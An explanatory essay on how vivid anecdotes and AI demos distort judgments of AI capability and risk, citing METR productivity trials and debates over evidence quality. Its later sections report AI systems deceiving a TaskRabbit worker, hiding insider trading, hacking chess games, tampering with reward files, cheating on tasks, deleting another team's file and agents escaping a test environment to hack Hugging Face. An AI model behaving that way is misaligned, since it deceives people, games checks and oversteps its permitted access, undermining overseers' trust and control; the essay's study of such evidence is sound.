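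None of this helps someone who remembers the statistic but still gives it too little weight, though training might. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argue that people already have rough statistical intuitions but apply them selectively. If a man says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys, we see why he is puzzled, but the same remark about three grandchildren sounds odd. People use these intuitions more when the role of chance is obvious. In an earlier study, the great majority of answers about things like lotteries took chance into account, but only about a quarter of answers about subjective matters, such as choosing between two courses, did so.

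In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is usually a better guide than a small one. Some read a four-page explanation about drawing coloured gumballs from an urn, while others studied three worked examples. Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems, such as which of two makes of car would need fewer repairs. Both kinds of training made people reason statistically more often and better, and the examples helped as much with kinds of problem they had not covered as with those they had.

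The instructions gave the trained participants a hint by telling them that the law might help with many of the problems. But in a later experiment, Fong and colleagues found that formal training in statistics could help even when they tested people completely outside the setting of the training. This is the best evidence that people can learn to handle the car buyer's problem. However, it concerns how people reason with evidence on the page, so it is weak evidence of what they will remember next week.

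Just knowing that a story should not count seems less effective. When Musolff and colleagues told people in advance that the story was irrelevant, it still added 3.1 points. Across two experiments with 2,000 people, most of the effect came from those who later admitted using the story. Perhaps they could not correct for it, or thought a bad clue was better than none. Among people who denied using it, the story added 0.9 points, about a third of the effect in the whole sample. That figure is too uncertain to show that stories influence people unconsciously.

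The participants in these experiments received no general warning about the power of stories, so the results don't directly test Heuer's advice to give anecdotes little weight. They suggest that a reader who tries to follow that advice may discount a story less than intended. Musolff and colleagues propose answering a false story with a true one instead of a statistic, but they did not test this, and a second story could push people too far the other way.

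## How do demos and anecdotes affect judgments of AI's abilities and risks?

A demo is an example of an AI system's behaviour, chosen to make a point about what the system can do or how dangerous it is. Most demos are concrete and easy to picture, so they are vivid in Nisbett and Ross's sense. Their value as evidence depends largely on how they were chosen.

Suppose a company releases a video of its system completing a difficult task, and we want to know whether the system succeeds 80% of the time or only 5% of the time. If the company committed in advance to filming a single try, a success is 16 times as likely from the better system. But the company may have filmed many tries and released the best one. The chance that the weaker system succeeds at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises quickly:

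| Tries | Weaker system succeeds at least once | Better system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| 5 | 23% | Almost 100% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | Almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 92% | Almost 100% | 1.08 |

A success picked from 50 tries is therefore almost no evidence of which system we are watching, much like the complaint that Heuer's car buyer overhears among fifty Volvo owners. The number of failures would be far better evidence than the video, since 49 failures in 50 tries would all but rule out the better system. The same applies to screenshots of a chatbot's silly mistakes. If a chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong, anyone who asks it 50 questions will probably get a mistake to post.

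Selection matters much less when the question is whether something is possible, because one case is enough to settle it. Such a case, called an existence proof, shows that something can happen but not how often it does. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, says that every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse, so a single map of that kind without one refutes it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the example is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The counterexample would refute the conjecture even if the model had first failed on a thousand others, but those failures would matter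 to a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the model.

### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge AI from their own experience, because they never see how long the same task would have taken them without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they regularly worked on. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the programmer could use AI. The table compares what people expected with what happened:

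| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers finished the study believing that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down by about that much. Vividness may have contributed to this error, since a programmer may remember the bug that AI fixed in seconds better than the half-hour spent checking its other suggestions. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the forecasts suggest that it cannot be the main one, because the economists and machine-learning experts, who had no memories of these tasks, were further from the truth than the programmers were.

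This result is now dated. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had worked on them for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up programmers even in this setting. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero.

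METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. A company that shows only its best video makes a system look better than it is, but these programmers probably made AI look less useful than it was, because they held back some of the tasks where it helped most.

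Self-reported gains have remained much larger. In February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the first trial, reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. In a separate analysis of seven staff members' work with a coding agent, METR (2026) estimated that the agent reduced the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the benefit, because the analysis covers only tasks that people chose to do with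 the agent.

There is a good argument for sometimes trusting a recent case over an older average, because AI improves so quickly that a careful trial may describe systems few people still use by the time it appears. Platformer, a technology newsletter, makes this point about METR's first trial. One of the programmers who took part wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that people who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake. Someone who tries a current model on their own task has only one case, but it involves the system they want to judge.

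The argument works only for cases that nobody has selected, so it does not apply to the promotional video. The first trial's finding about how much AI speeds up programmers may also go out of date sooner than its finding about how well they judge their own speed, because the speedup depends on the AI. Programmers' judgment depends mostly on the programmers themselves, and METR has not shown that it has improved.

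### The TaskRabbit story

Some of the best-known evidence that AI is dangerous also consists of single cases. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on how the model behaved in testing, described an attempt to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and deceived the worker by pretending to be blind. The story later appeared in a *New York Times* article about how AI could destroy humanity.

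Retellings of the TaskRabbit story often leave out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit, and that the researcher browsed the web for the model because it could not do so itself, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper adds that the prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher gave the model any hints about lying.

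Given these details, the story shows at most that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie while a person carried out much of the plan. To readers who don't know them, it seems to show that the model thought of hiring a human, found one and lied to get what it wanted. If the researcher had also encouraged the lie, an obedient model would have been about as likely to tell it as a deceitful one, so the lie would be weak evidence that GPT-4 was deceitful. Correcting the story may not fully undo its influence, since people continue to be swayed by stories they know are irrelevant.

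Summerfield and colleagues use the story to illustrate a wider problem in research on scheming, where an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argue that this research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Washoe might have been inventing a word or naming the water and then the bird, and nobody had worked out how often apt pairs of signs would occur by chance among all the others.

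The psychologist Herb Terrace began his own project hoping that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. According to Summerfield and colleagues, funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results. The anecdotes reported by researchers had been accurate, but they had reported the impressive ones and ignored the rest.

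The comparison is useful, but Summerfield and colleagues also argue mostly from examples. They do not count how many papers on scheming depend on anecdotes, and they grant that most of the papers give some figures. In one experiment they discuss, AI models played chess against a much stronger program, and the researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 "often" hacked the game. o3 tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74% of games, and R1 in 8%. A reader who saw one transcript from each model could not tell how much these rates differed.

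Researchers can reply that they never meant their cases to show how common a behaviour is. In one experiment, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio acted on an insider tip and sometimes hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they were studying a single example and treated it as an existence proof. One case can be enough to show that a dangerous behaviour is possible, as with a missile test. Waiting for precise rates could also be risky if the behaviour is catastrophic.

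This reply is fair if the case shows the behaviour being claimed. When researchers tell a model to deceive and it does, they show that it can deceive on request, not that it deceives unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that caveats get lost when other people cite the work. They recommend that researchers report examples together with how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. But they accept that, because models change so quickly, researchers may sometimes be right to publish before running every control.

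### How often do AI agents cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports frequencies of this kind, including how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is a good anecdote about careless AI, but the tracker also provides cheating rates for different models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

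Anecdotes are a poor way to detect these differences. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, someone who runs it 500 times has a 98% chance of seeing it cheat at least once, so a determined critic could produce an alarming transcript from the best model as well as the worst. A famous incident can also mislead. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Yet OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anyone who judged which company's agents cheat most from that incident alone would probably have been wrong, although OpenAI may have improved its models since July. The incident still matters, because a rare failure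 can be serious.

Rates can mislead too. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, and agents may behave differently in ordinary use. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8%. Another test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 models, but its results can't easily be put on the same scale as Gray Swan's.

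We can't calculate a failure rate from anecdotes alone, however many we collect. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users have reported online, and classifies about 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. These reports help us learn what kinds of things go wrong, but to say how often, we would need to know how many times people used the agents without incident. People are also more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that tidied them.

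### Victims and statistics

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested whether stories about victims make people more worried about AI than statistics do. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia before and after each read a short text about one risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each text described an individual victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it more. Readers also rated the stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that this vividness accounted for the difference in concern.

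The result is consistent with the finding of Freling and colleagues that anecdotes are most persuasive relative to statistics when the threat is severe. However, the experiment measured people's concern without a correct level to compare it with, so the stories may have made readers too worried, or less complacent about a real danger. The most compelling text, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one that described a hypothetical event instead of something from the news. It was therefore no evidence that such attacks happen, although it may have helped readers imagine how bad one would be.

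The evidence that vividness caused the difference is also weaker than it looks, because Ward and colleagues did not vary vividness separately. They compared text about one person with text about many, then asked readers how vivid the text was. Readers who were upset by a story might have called it vivid for that reason, so the ratings might partly measure the effect they are supposed to explain.

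An earlier study did vary the two separately. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, investigated why people will spend more to save a known person than to save an unknown one. Their example is Jessica McClure, a toddler trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987, whose family received over $700,000 in donations. Many of their colleagues assumed vividness explained the difference. In their first experiment, some people rated how important it was to rescue an injured motorist described as "a person" and one described as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents. Only 8 people rated the secretary's rescue as more important, 13 rated the anonymous person's as more important, and 64 rated them equally.

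In the second experiment, 121 airport visitors read about a man or woman trapped after an earthquake and said how strongly they would support closing a busy road to make the rescue safer. Adding personal details, with or without a photograph, made no significant difference. The share of the endangered group that could be saved seemed to matter more. In the first experiment, people tended to consider it more important to save 25 out of 25 people at a dangerous junction than 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads each year. A known victim, such as one person trapped in a well, is an extreme case because saving that person saves the whole endangered group.

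Both studies can be right. In their tests of vividness, Jenni and Loewenstein always compared one victim with one victim, while Ward and colleagues compared a victim with a statistic. Perhaps a single person moves readers more than a number does, and extra detail about that person adds little. But the groups in the earthquake experiment had only 35 to 41 people each, so Jenni and Loewenstein could easily have missed a small effect of vividness. Supporting an expensive rescue is also different from worrying about a technology.

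### Why some sceptics are unmoved

Some people who are worried about AI argue that even an alarming demo often won't convince those who doubt that AI could be catastrophic, although stories can raise the public's concern. A sceptic who understands the technology can examine the prompt, the code and the training data, and conclude that the system was always going to behave that way. Since the behaviour doesn't surprise them, they see no reason to change their mind.

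People may interpret a demo according to what they already expect. In Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad behaviour, then gave it a chance to edit the file that calculated its reward. It did so very rarely, and often told the user when it did. Someone who already expects AI systems to tamper with their rewards would see this as an early sign. A sceptic may reply that the researchers trained the model to misbehave and left the file where it could find it.

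Sceptics are sometimes right to discount a demo. If a model pursues a goal because the prompt told it to do so at any cost, we would expect the same behaviour whether or not AI is likely to escape human control, so the demo should hardly change anyone's view. But almost any behaviour can seem predictable once we have seen it and read the code, so a sceptic who has an explanation for every demo may be relying on hindsight.

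A demo may also address a point that the sceptic already accepts. Some people agree that a model could behave badly but think that companies would notice or governments would step in. A film of a model misbehaving in a laboratory provides little evidence of how either would respond. Others doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous, and for them a demo of ability is more relevant than one of bad intentions.

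Supporters of demos respond that weak ones have damaged the method's reputation. Someone who doubts that a small metal object can kill at a distance will believe it after watching a gun hit an apple across a field. Demos can also reach people who would not have predicted the behaviour, even if experts would. Researchers could test whether experts would have predicted it by describing the set-up to them and recording their predictions before running the demo. Correct predictions would support the sceptic's claim that the result was obvious, while wrong ones would make the demo harder to dismiss.
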